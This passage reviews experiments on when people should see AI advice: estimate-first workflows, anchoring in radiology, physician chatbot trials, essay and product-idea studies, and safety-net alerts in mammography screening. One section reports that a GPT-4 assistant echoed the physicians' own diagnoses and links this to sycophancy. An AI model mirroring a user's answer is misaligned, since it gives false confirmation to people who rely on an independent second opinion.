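Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They used a short questionnaire to split participants into a high half and a low half. On the full task, correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half, and only the first gain was statistically significant. But the two halves improved almost equally at finding the main ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half, and both gains were significant.

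With forcing, overreliance on the AI for the main ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in the half of participants who enjoy thinking more, and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the drop could be due to chance. The people who enjoy thinking more had therefore accepted more of the AI's wrong choices to begin with. Forcing also lowered their trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other half's ratings did not change significantly. The claim that forcing widens the gap between the two groups is thus plausible for the harder task but weak for the easier one.

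### Tests with radiologists

Professionals may behave differently because they have habits and knowledge that lay participants lack. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs, looking for 33 possible findings in each image. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their diagnoses. The AI gave a likelihood for each finding, with a red flag if it was at least 60%. Between 10 and 13 experts had previously labelled each image, and the researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of those experts had marked it.

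When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first radiologists marked it as present 71% of the time and the estimate-first radiologists 65%. To isolate the effect of the flag, the researchers compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold, which should be similar apart from the flag. The probability that a radiologist marked a finding jumped at the threshold by 0.24 in the AI-first group and by 0.11 in the estimate-first group, a statistically significant difference.

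The second jump is surprisingly large, given that the estimate-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. In 47 of these changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which is about 4% of all flagged findings. Unless those changes were concentrated just above the threshold, the flags can't have caused a jump of 0.11. The regression may exaggerate the effect of the flags in both groups, although the gap between the groups still suggests anchoring.

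Based on the number of revisions, the radiologists in the estimate-first group agreed with about 61% of the AI's flags before seeing them and 65% afterwards. If the AI-first group would also have agreed with 61% unaided, seeing the flags from the start raised its agreement by 10 points, compared with 4 points for the estimate-first group.

Most of the difference between the groups came from findings that need no urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first radiologists marked it 76% of the time and the others 65%. For critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists took more care over critical findings, but they ran this analysis only after seeing the main results.

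Diagnostic accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the estimate-first group, compared with 94% for the AI alone. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present, and a radiologist who marked everything as absent would have scored 93%. A more informative comparison uses the findings on which experts usually agree and separates the AI's correct answers from its errors. When the AI was right, the AI-first radiologists were right 96% of the time and the estimate-first radiologists 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but with standard errors of up to 4 points, it could also be due to chance.

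The extra step didn't seem to take longer. The average time per image was 189 seconds in the AI-first group and 191 seconds in the estimate-first group. But the fastest radiologist averaged about one minute and the slowest more than six, so with so few people the experiment could have missed a difference of a minute or more. The estimate-first radiologists were less inclined to feel that the AI had sped them up, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, against 4.2 in the AI-first group. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, against 36%, though this difference was not statistically significant.

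Radiologists in the estimate-first group were also less likely to say they would ask a colleague for help when they disagreed with the AI. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the estimate-first group 6%. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues take this to mean that the AI-first radiologists considered the AI's output more seriously. If so, recording an estimate first may protect radiologists from wrong advice partly by making them pay less attention to all of the AI's advice.

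The experiment was small, and the researchers used a lenient standard, accepting results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. The difference between 71% and 65% just met that standard, with a probability of 7%. The radiologists also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, and they had only one image per dog and no medical history.

In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018) found a clearer drawback. Three radiologists assessed breast lesions in 500 ultrasound cases. They scored each case alone, then again after seeing an AI's assessment. At least four weeks later, they scored 450 of the cases with the AI's assessment visible from the start. The researchers measured performance by the *area under the curve*, the probability that a reader gives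 a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Alone | Estimate-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

The AI alone scored 0.865. All three radiologists improved significantly when they saw its assessment from the start, but none did when they read the case and made their own estimate first. On average, making their own estimate first led to only about half as much improvement.

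This comparison favours the AI-first readings because they always came second, after the radiologists had seen the cases and used the system. Some of the researchers also worked for the company behind the AI. Still, the result makes sense when an AI is much better than its users, since anything that makes them give it less weight will reduce accuracy.

The AI-first readings were also less independent, so three radiologists' readings of a lesion would have provided less than three separate opinions. When the radiologists saw the AI's assessment from the start, they agreed with one another more closely than each had agreed with herself when scoring the same cases alone on two occasions.

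Barinov and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little difference between the two orders. Those studies mostly tested systems that mark suspicious areas. If a radiologist has marked two areas and the software suggests a third, she can add it without retracting either of hers. If she has judged a lesion benign and the software assesses it as malignant, accepting that assessment means admitting she may have been wrong. On this view, recording an estimate first should lead radiologists to reject good advice less often in detection than in diagnosis.

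### Attachment to the recorded answer

The main drawback of recording an estimate first is that people may cling to it. Suppose a radiologist who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time each decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 34 cases in 100. The AI will be right in 27 of those and the radiologist in 7. If she switches to the AI's answer in a random 5% of the disagreements, her accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%, whereas always switching would raise it to 90%. She can exceed 90% only by recognising some of the 7 disagreements in which she is right.

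The veterinary radiologists switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues offer several explanations from psychology. People are reluctant to abandon work they have already done, they look for evidence that supports what they believe, and they regret a reversed decision more than one they stuck to, even when the reversal improved the outcome. Going back over a finished analysis also takes work. The radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it.

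The radiologists may also have had good reason to keep their answers. The earlier experts judged only 52% of the AI's flagged findings to be present, so a radiologist who had looked for a flagged finding and not seen it was often right not to revise. Researchers therefore can't infer stubbornness from a low revision rate alone, or anchoring from a high weight of advice.

Lay people revise far more readily, at least in some settings. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave each of 81 people eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence, heard a recorded AI recommendation, and chose again. The researchers scripted the recommendations to agree with the first choice half the time and contradict it otherwise. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI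 contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed.

These participants had no medical training and only one answer to reconsider, whereas the veterinary radiologists had a form with 33 findings. The AI's recommendation also came with a two- or three-sentence reason. Any of these differences could explain why these participants deferred to the AI so much more often than the radiologists did. The experiment can't show whether they were right to defer, because the researchers didn't count any of the three diagnoses as correct. It also had no group that saw the AI's recommendation first, so it doesn't show how much recording an answer beforehand reduced deference.

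Agreement could also do harm, because participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them but hardly less confident when it contradicted them. Some extra confidence is reasonable if the two judgments are independent. In the biopsy example, when the radiologist and the AI agree, they are right about 95% of the time. But if a blurred image has misled both, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and recording an answer first does not expose the error. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that in the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, an AI prediction that matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake.

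People are also more likely to keep answers they feel sure of. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an analysis of 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of 2 would have a 16% chance at a confidence of 5. The analysis adjusted for whether the participant and the AI were right, so the participants weren't just keeping correct answers. But the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, and the sample was small.

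*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research showing that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment. But it also cites a study in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first.

One possible remedy is to record a probability instead of a verdict. A radiologist who has written "30% likely to be malignant" can move to 55% without contradicting herself, as she would have to if she had written "benign" and then decided the lesion was malignant. Green and Chen's participants recorded probabilities, and their final answers were better than their first ones in both settings, but they were lay people with no professional pride at stake. The radiologists in the ultrasound experiment also gave a percentage, alongside a BI-RADS category, and still gained no significant benefit from seeing the AI's assessment afterwards.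 The veterinary radiologists had a likelihood slider next to their yes-or-no answers, yet rarely revised those answers. A probability may help only if the user doesn't have to commit to a verdict at the same time, but none of these experiments compared the two formats directly.

Another remedy is to ask for a second look only where the person and the AI disagree. Fogliato and colleagues mention this but didn't test it. It would reduce the effort of reopening a case more than the reluctance to admit a mistake. In their experiment, the radiologists' first answers conflicted with the AI's on roughly four of the 33 findings per image, so a program that listed only those findings would have spared them going through the whole form again.

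If the radiologist revisits a finding only when she is prompted about a disagreement with the AI, every change she makes will be toward the AI's answer, and she won't catch the errors they share. A hospital could offset this by occasionally asking for a second look at a case where the two agree, without telling her whether they agreed.

A hospital could also leave the radiologist's first answer unchanged and use a formula to combine it with the AI's. Her attachment to that answer would then do no harm, but she could not reject an AI output she can see is absurd. A less drastic approach is to send serious disagreements to a second radiologist, who has no recorded answer to defend.

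Some designers may prefer to ask for a first answer only in selected cases. With a chatbot, working on the problem alone before starting the conversation is the equivalent of recording an estimate.

### Patients' trust

Patients may care how their doctor uses an AI interface. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in which members of the German public imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In the first, 489 participants read about a doctor who worked without AI, with software that highlighted features in retinal images, or with software that also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. When asked what would increase their trust, some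 participants suggested that the doctor state a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that idea. When the software suggested a diagnosis, trust averaged 4.87 if the doctor looked at the images and the suggestion together, and 5.35 if the doctor gave an assessment first. Trust in a doctor without AI averaged 5.17. When the software only highlighted features, the order made almost no difference, with averages of 5.51 and 5.54. So participants objected to a diagnosis that might sway the doctor, and having the doctor give an assessment first largely removed that objection.

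The effect on behaviour is less certain. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice was 5.38 when the doctor saw the suggested diagnosis from the start and 5.67 when the doctor judged first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Willingness was high in every group, perhaps because every consultation ended with a worrying result that needed action.

The doctor in the estimate-first version also told the patient about the assessment before consulting the AI. Patients might react to that openness as much as to the order, in which case a hospital that adopts estimate-first without mentioning it would gain no trust. The participants were mostly women and had an average age of 25, while some of the eye diseases in the stories are more common in older people. Their trust also reflects their expectation that the workflow would protect doctors from wrong advice, and they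 had no way of knowing whether it does.

The timing of the AI's advice may also affect how people assign blame. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mock malpractice experiment in which lay people judged a doctor who had rejected correct AI advice about a CT scan. They penalised the doctor more for reading the scan once, with the advice in view, than for reading it first without the advice and then again with it. If real juries react the same way, doctors have a legal reason to record their own reading before they look at the AI's.

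## Working alone first when the assistant is a chatbot

An estimate-first program for mammograms hides one grade and reveals it once, but a chatbot produces explanations, drafts and replies over many turns, and any of them can influence the user. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what could explain a patient's fever and painful joints, and the first cause it lists is lupus, an autoimmune disease. She then asks about blood tests for lupus, and after that about treatment. She has stopped considering infections without having accepted any recommendation, and she may never ask the patient about a recent trip abroad.

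The doctor can also influence the chatbot. If she writes that she suspects lupus and asks for its opinion, its reply will depend on her suspicion as well as the symptoms. Software that grades an image without input from the radiologist doesn't have this problem.

Writing down an answer before opening the chat also takes more effort than choosing a BI-RADS category, because a useful answer may include several possible diagnoses, the evidence for each and a plan.

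### A trial with 70 physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared working alone first with using the assistant first. They gave 70 American physicians an hour each to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The assistant was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

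The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the chat and could use the AI's analysis from the start. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted both the case and their answers into the chat. The AI returned its own analysis, followed by a table that compared it with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. The physicians could discuss the case with the AI before deciding whether to revise their answers. The comparison table was optional in the AI-first group.

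Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked 254 completed cases on a 19-point scale. The average score was 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the estimate-first group, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. *From Tool to Teammate* gives the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, in both the 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026. Both versions also mention a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably a rounded median and the 87% a mean. The 87% is the better comparison because the physicians' scores are means.

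The 75% comes from the estimate-first group's first answers, because no separate group worked without AI. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any benefit of looking at the case again.

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 percentage points), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient most directly. These are worth 4 of the 19 points for each case, so the advantage was about a third of a point per case. The groups scored almost equally on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

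As in the ultrasound experiment, physicians who saw the AI's assessment from the start may have scored higher because they followed a more accurate AI more closely. After physicians in the estimate-first group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But Everett and colleagues did not separate the cases that the AI got wrong, so the trial doesn't show whether answering first protected physicians from bad advice.

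Answering first took slightly longer (688 seconds per case versus 631), though this could also be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six estimate-first physicians who hadn't followed instructions. The estimate-first physicians also talked less with the AI. A third of them sent nothing beyond the required case and answers, compared with 11% of the AI-first group, but all of them still changed something after reading the AI's analysis.

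### AI output anchored on the user's answer

Under the custom instructions, the model was to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. But the estimate-first physicians pasted the case and their answers together, so both were in the model's input when it generated its supposedly independent analysis. The person running the sessions noticed signs that the instruction wasn't working.

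The researchers then examined 29 sessions from each group, all on the same two cases. In 48% of the estimate-first sessions, the AI's list of five diagnoses included all three of the physician's. They also compared the estimate-first physicians' diagnoses with analyses from the AI-first group, which the model had produced without seeing any physician's answers. In these comparisons, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

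The researchers ran this check after the trial and used another language model to decide which diagnoses matched. Still, the gap between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss. When the AI's list includes all three of the physician's diagnoses, at most two of its five suggestions can be new to her. She may also take the overlap as confirmation, even though the AI had already been given her answer. Lay people took agreement as confirmation when a scripted AI agreed with their diagnosis.

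The tumour-cell example shows how this can reduce accuracy. The pathologist's error is 10, the AI's is 6 and she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3, for a final error of 7.2. Now suppose the AI sees her estimate first and moves 30% of the way toward it. Her final answer becomes

0.7 × hers + 0.3 × (0.7 × the AI's + 0.3 × hers) = 0.79 × hers + 0.21 × the AI's

Here "the AI's" means the estimate the AI would have given independently. The final error rises to 8.0 because someone who already gave the AI too little weight now gives it even less. The gap between the two visible estimates also shrinks by 30%, which makes a serious mistake by either the person or the AI harder to notice.

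Everett and colleagues connect the problem to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train many models on human ratings of their output, and if raters prefer agreement, the training will encourage it. The overlap might also occur simply because a language model's output depends on everything in its input.

The echo may also partly explain why the estimate-first physicians scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, because it made their second opinion less independent. Their reluctance to revise may have contributed less to the lower scores than it seems.

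A program could avoid the echo by running the AI on the case before it receives the user's view:

1. The program sends only the case to the model and stores the analysis without showing it.
2. The physician records her own answer.
3. The program reveals the stored analysis.
4. The program sends both answers to the model, which compares them, and the conversation begins.

The model can generate its answer while the physician is working, so working alone first adds little waiting. Everett and colleagues warn against giving a chatbot the clinician's answer before asking for its own, but they didn't test a version in which the chatbot answered without seeing the clinician's answer. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can approximate this by writing her answer elsewhere and pasting in only the case.

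A doctor's description of the case may still reveal her opinion to the chatbot. If she suspects lupus, she might mention a rash and leave out a trip abroad. This could not happen in the trial because every physician pasted the same prepared text. The chatbot may also change a correct analysis if she later objects to it. Keeping the original analysis on screen would at least let her see that it had changed.

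### A fixed suggestion for kidney cases

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) avoided the echo by using a fixed suggestion instead of a live chat. Its 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of complex cases. Participants in the AI group answered each case, saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the participant's top three diagnoses included the right one.

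Participants without AI were right 37.2% of the time and those with AI 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. Participants with AI therefore gained only about half of what they could have gained by always using GPT-5's answer. They corrected a wrong first answer in 85 of the 178 cases where GPT-5 was right. The veterinary radiologists switched to the AI's answer far less often.

Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 seem to be all the correct first answers in the AI group, including those that GPT-5 agreed with. If so, fewer than 69 were followed by an incorrect suggestion, and the trial provides little evidence of how often such a suggestion would mislead a specialist.

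The AI group's first answers were also surprisingly poor, with only 25.4% correct, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw a suggestion. The AI group was less experienced, with a median of 10 years against 15, but its members may also have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Green and Chen's estimate-first participants gave better first answers than people without AI, but those participants were paid, whereas the kidney trial used unpaid volunteers.

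The trial had no AI-first group, so it can't show whether answering first helped or hurt. The control group also had no other sources to consult, so AI might help doctors less when they can look things up.

### Essays written in 10 or 30 minutes

With a longer task, a chatbot can influence people even if they never ask it for a recommendation. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 online participants play city council members. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to help deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and justify their decision in an essay, using seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability.

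They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot with access to all the documents during the first third of that time, some during the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The average scores were:

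| Chatbot access | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, both groups that had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than the group that got it late, but not significantly better than the group without it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly. So the evidence that early access hurts when people have enough time is indirect, coming mainly from a statistically significant interaction, which means that the effect of access timing differed between the short and long tasks.

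Extra time may have helped some participants more than others because they used it to come up with more arguments of their own. Without a chatbot, people with 30 minutes made an average of 2.1 more valid arguments that had not appeared in any chatbot reply than people with 10 minutes. The difference was 1.8 with late access, 0.3 with early access and 0.1 with continuous access. The early group had 20 minutes alone after the chatbot disappeared, as long as the late group had before it appeared, but seems to have made less use of that time.

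Few participants copied the chatbot's text. Many of those with early access asked it to summarise or clarify the documents. On the 30-minute task, people with continuous access opened fewer documents while writing than people without a chatbot (an average of 2.4 against 3.6) and remembered the main ideas of fewer (2.0 against 3.0). A summary can therefore narrow someone's judgment without recommending anything, because it affects what they read next.

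When people had 30 minutes to work, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those without it, although they made about as many arguments. Eight participants who had argued only against the offer added an average of about two arguments for it, all of which had appeared in the chatbot's replies. When people had 10 minutes, late access lasted barely three minutes, and 38% of that group said they used the chatbot little or not at all.

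Zhi and colleagues saw no misrepresentation of the documents when they tested the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether working alone first helps people catch false statements. In two earlier experiments they mention, mathematics students did better on tests if they tried problems before seeing an AI's explanation, and writers had more original ideas if they used AI only in the second half of their time.

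### Teams choosing product ideas

In an experiment on creative work, early access to a chatbot was better. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three students designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 for a final review. Some had a chatbot during the search, some during selection, some throughout and some never. Four raters with industry experience scored the proposals for creativity.

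Teams that had the chatbot during the search averaged 4.88, and teams that had it throughout did about equally well. Teams that had it only during selection averaged 4.52, which was significantly lower than 4.88 but not significantly different from the 4.39 average of teams without AI.

Teams with early access ended the search with about 20 ideas on average, compared with 4 for teams without AI, and narrowed them to about three proposals. Teams with late access also reached the selection stage with about 4 ideas. In that stage, 29% of their requests were for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams with continuous access. Only 5% of the text that late-access teams submitted matched anything from the search stage. They submitted more proposals than teams without AI (3.6 against 2.1), but the proposals were not detectably better.

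Only the person who asked the chatbot a question could see its reply. With late access, 9.6% of the AI's ideas entered the final submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% with early access. The rest of the team had little chance to question those ideas before they went in.

The researchers told the chatbot to supply many ideas during the search and to help refine them during selection, so the two groups used slightly different assistants. Those instructions could explain part of the difference in ratings. Another group had early access with a warning under every reply that the AI might be inaccurate. In that group, 47% of submitted sentences closely matched the AI's output, down from 65% without the warning, but ratings did not change significantly.

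### What could reconcile the results

No experiment compared these kinds of task directly, so any explanation of why the best order differs is an interpretation. On the 30-minute essays and in the product teams, people who got the chatbot late scored about the same on average as people who never had it. The results differed for early access, which helped the product teams but seemed to hold back the essay writers who had plenty of time.

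One possible reason is that early AI output helps when it supplies something people couldn't have produced in the time available, and hurts when it replaces work they need to do themselves. A team can judge a product idea without having thought of it, so a longer list gives it more to choose from. An essay writer who reads a summary instead of the documents misses details that could have led to further arguments. She loses less if she has only 10 minutes, because she couldn't have studied all seven documents anyway. The physicians' cases were short enough to read in full, and the AI added medical knowledge they couldn't have acquired in 10 minutes.

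People also need time to use what the AI gives them. The late group on the 10-minute essay had too little time, and the late-access product teams had to develop new ideas while finishing their proposals. The estimate-first physicians had no time limit on individual cases, and the program required them to either revise or keep their answers. This may be why they benefited from the AI even though they answered first.

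Huang and colleagues propose that the effect of the AI's ideas depends on whether they arrive before or after people compare their options and commit to a few. This fits their own results and could explain why late access did not raise essay scores, since some writers had already made up their minds. But it doesn't explain why early access seemed to hold back writers with 30 minutes, who received the AI's output before they had settled on a position. The researchers suggest varying the moment of selection independently of elapsed time, which would test their account.

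The scoring rules may also explain some of the disagreement. The essay score rose with each additional valid argument, whereas the product raters judged the average quality of a team's proposals. Huang and colleagues calculate that with a bonus of just 0.1 points per proposal, late access would have been significantly better than no AI.

A study could repeat the 30-minute essay task, giving people early access to either a chatbot that only summarises documents or one that only suggests arguments. This would test whether early output does harm by replacing necessary work. If it does, people given summaries should write worse essays than people given arguments, because they have more reason to skip the reading.

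## Keeping the recommendation out of the main workflow

An estimate-first program shows the AI's answer on every case, even when it only repeats what the user wrote. Other designs keep the answer out of the main workflow and show it only on request, only when it conflicts with the user's finished reading, or not at all. How well they protect independent judgment depends on what the user can infer before the answer appears.

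| Design | When the AI's answer appears | What the user can infer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Button | When the user clicks | Nothing, if the button looks the same on every case |
| Second-reader mode | After an unaided reading of each case | Nothing about the case |
| Safety net | After a finished reading, if the AI disagrees | Nothing during the reading; afterwards, no alert means no strong objection |
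| Sealed opinion | Never, for the first reader | The first reader: nothing. The person who settles disputes: that the AI and the first reader disagreed |
| Lower placement | When the user scrolls down | Nothing, unless the user scrolls down first |

Small details can undo any of these designs. If the button turns red when the AI has found something, a radiologist knows the AI's answer without clicking. If the program puts suspicious cases at the top of her list, she can guess the answer before she opens the image.

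### Second-reader and concurrent use

In second-reader mode, the radiologist finishes her own reading and then turns on the AI's marks. This resembles estimate-first designs, except that the software might not require her to record her first reading. The usual alternative is *concurrent* use, in which the marks are visible from the start. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, developers have validated most commercial systems for one of these two modes.

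Much of the evidence comes from software that marks lung nodules (small round spots that can be early cancers) on CT scans. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies with 805 patients. In the five that used second-reader mode, radiologists found 21–74% of nodules alone and 38–86% with the software. In the three that used concurrent mode, including one that tested both modes, the share rose from 64–72% to 80–84%. These ranges don't show which mode is better, because the studies differed in their scans, software and readers.

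The review is also inconclusive about time. Second-reader use added an average of 78 seconds per scan, with a 95% confidence interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. Concurrent use saved 11 seconds, but that figure comes from two studies and could be off by about eight minutes in either direction. Four of the five studies that counted false positives found between 0.05 and 1.86 more per scan with the software.

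Experiments that directly compared the two modes produced conflicting results on accuracy. *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes University of Verona research in which readers found more nodules with second-reader use than with concurrent use but took significantly longer. In *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*, six radiologists read 50 scans in both modes and were significantly faster with concurrent use. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010), which may cover the same experiment, reports that the two modes were about equally accurate. According to the European guide, concurrent use is faster and, in several studies, only minimally less accurate.

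In second-reader mode, the radiologist does her usual reading and then checks the software's marks, so the work takes longer unless she hurries the first reading because she knows help is coming. Concurrent use can save time, but perhaps partly because she searches less of the image herself. A hospital that buys AI to shorten reading times therefore has a reason to choose concurrent use, even though it protects independent judgment less.

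These results concern detection. Showing the AI's output later may reduce accuracy more in diagnosis than in detection, as it seemed to in the ultrasound experiment by Barinov and colleagues.

### A safety net in German breast screening

A safety net avoids most of the extra work of second-reader mode because the radiologist sees nothing from the AI unless it disagrees with her finished reading. The largest test of this design was in Germany's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they and a head radiologist decide at a consensus conference whether to recall the woman for more tests.

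*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in a program from the company Vara. Vara's program tags examinations that look highly unsuspicious as "normal" in the list of waiting cases. It also identifies highly suspicious examinations, but the radiologist first reads these without marks. If she judges one unsuspicious, an alert shows her the suspicious region and prompts her to accept or reject the AI's suggestion.

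The AI group consisted of 260,739 examinations in which at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's program. The safety net worked as follows:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about half of the accepted ones led to a recall. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may overstate the benefit, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them anyway. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers plan to follow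 those women for two to three years to look for cancers.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The 204 cancers found through the safety net amount to 0.8 per 1,000, which could account for most of the difference. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

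The comparison was not randomised, and the radiologists' choice of software depended on the AI's output. Some used Vara's program to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's program initially couldn't enlarge all four views of the breasts at once, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases, so the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusted for which radiologists read the examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

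This adjustment changes the recall results. Before it, the AI group had a higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and a smaller share of its recalled women had cancer (14.5% against 15.6%). After it, the AI group had a slightly lower recall rate, and a larger share of its recalled women had cancer (17.9% against 14.9%). The researchers also tested their method on a placebo comparison that should have shown no effect. They found a difference of only 0.8% in cancer detection, which is reassuring, although the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

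Finding more cancers may not mean better outcomes. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never becomes invasive. The increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. PRAIM also had no group that saw the AI's marks from the start, so it can't show whether holding them back was better.

### The burden of alerts

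Most alerts from a safety net will be false, even if the AI is good, because few of the examinations that a radiologist judges normal contain a cancer. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 mammograms, of which 60 show a cancer and 9,940 are healthy. She finds 50 of the cancers, misses 10 and judges all the healthy cases normal. The AI flags 5 of the 10 missed cancers and 1.5% of the healthy cases:

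false alerts = 0.015 × 9,940 ≈ 149

total alerts = 149 + 5 = 154

useful share = 5/154 ≈ 3%

She sees one alert in every 65 examinations, but a useful one only in every 2,000. After rejecting dozens of false alerts, she may start to dismiss them without looking again. Almost every dismissal will be correct, so she won't learn from experience that this is a mistake. But an examination she has judged normal has a 0.1% chance of containing a cancer, and an alert raises that to 3.2%. If she dismisses four in five alerts without looking again, the alerts will help her find one missed cancer on average instead of five.

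Alerts also take time. If each one adds a minute, the 154 alerts take about two and a half hours, or half an hour per cancer found. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, though some of that difference must be because the images were harder to read.

A hospital could set a stricter threshold. If the AI flagged only 0.5% of healthy cases and 4 of the missed cancers, the radiologist would see 54 alerts, and 7% of them would be useful. She might then take each one more seriously, which could make up for the cancer that the stricter threshold misses.

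PRAIM's alerts were more useful than those in the example, since about 9% of them led to a cancer diagnosis. This may be one reason radiologists accepted nearly half of them. But the study covers the radiologists' first months with the system, and Eisemann and colleagues caution that their behaviour may change as they become familiar with it.

The absence of an alert is also informative. In the example, if the radiologist judges an examination normal and no alert appears, the chance that it contains a cancer is 0.05%, half what it was before she knew the AI's response. She may read less carefully because she knows the safety net is there. If she missed 20 cancers instead of 10 and the safety net still caught half, 10 would remain undetected, as many as without AI.

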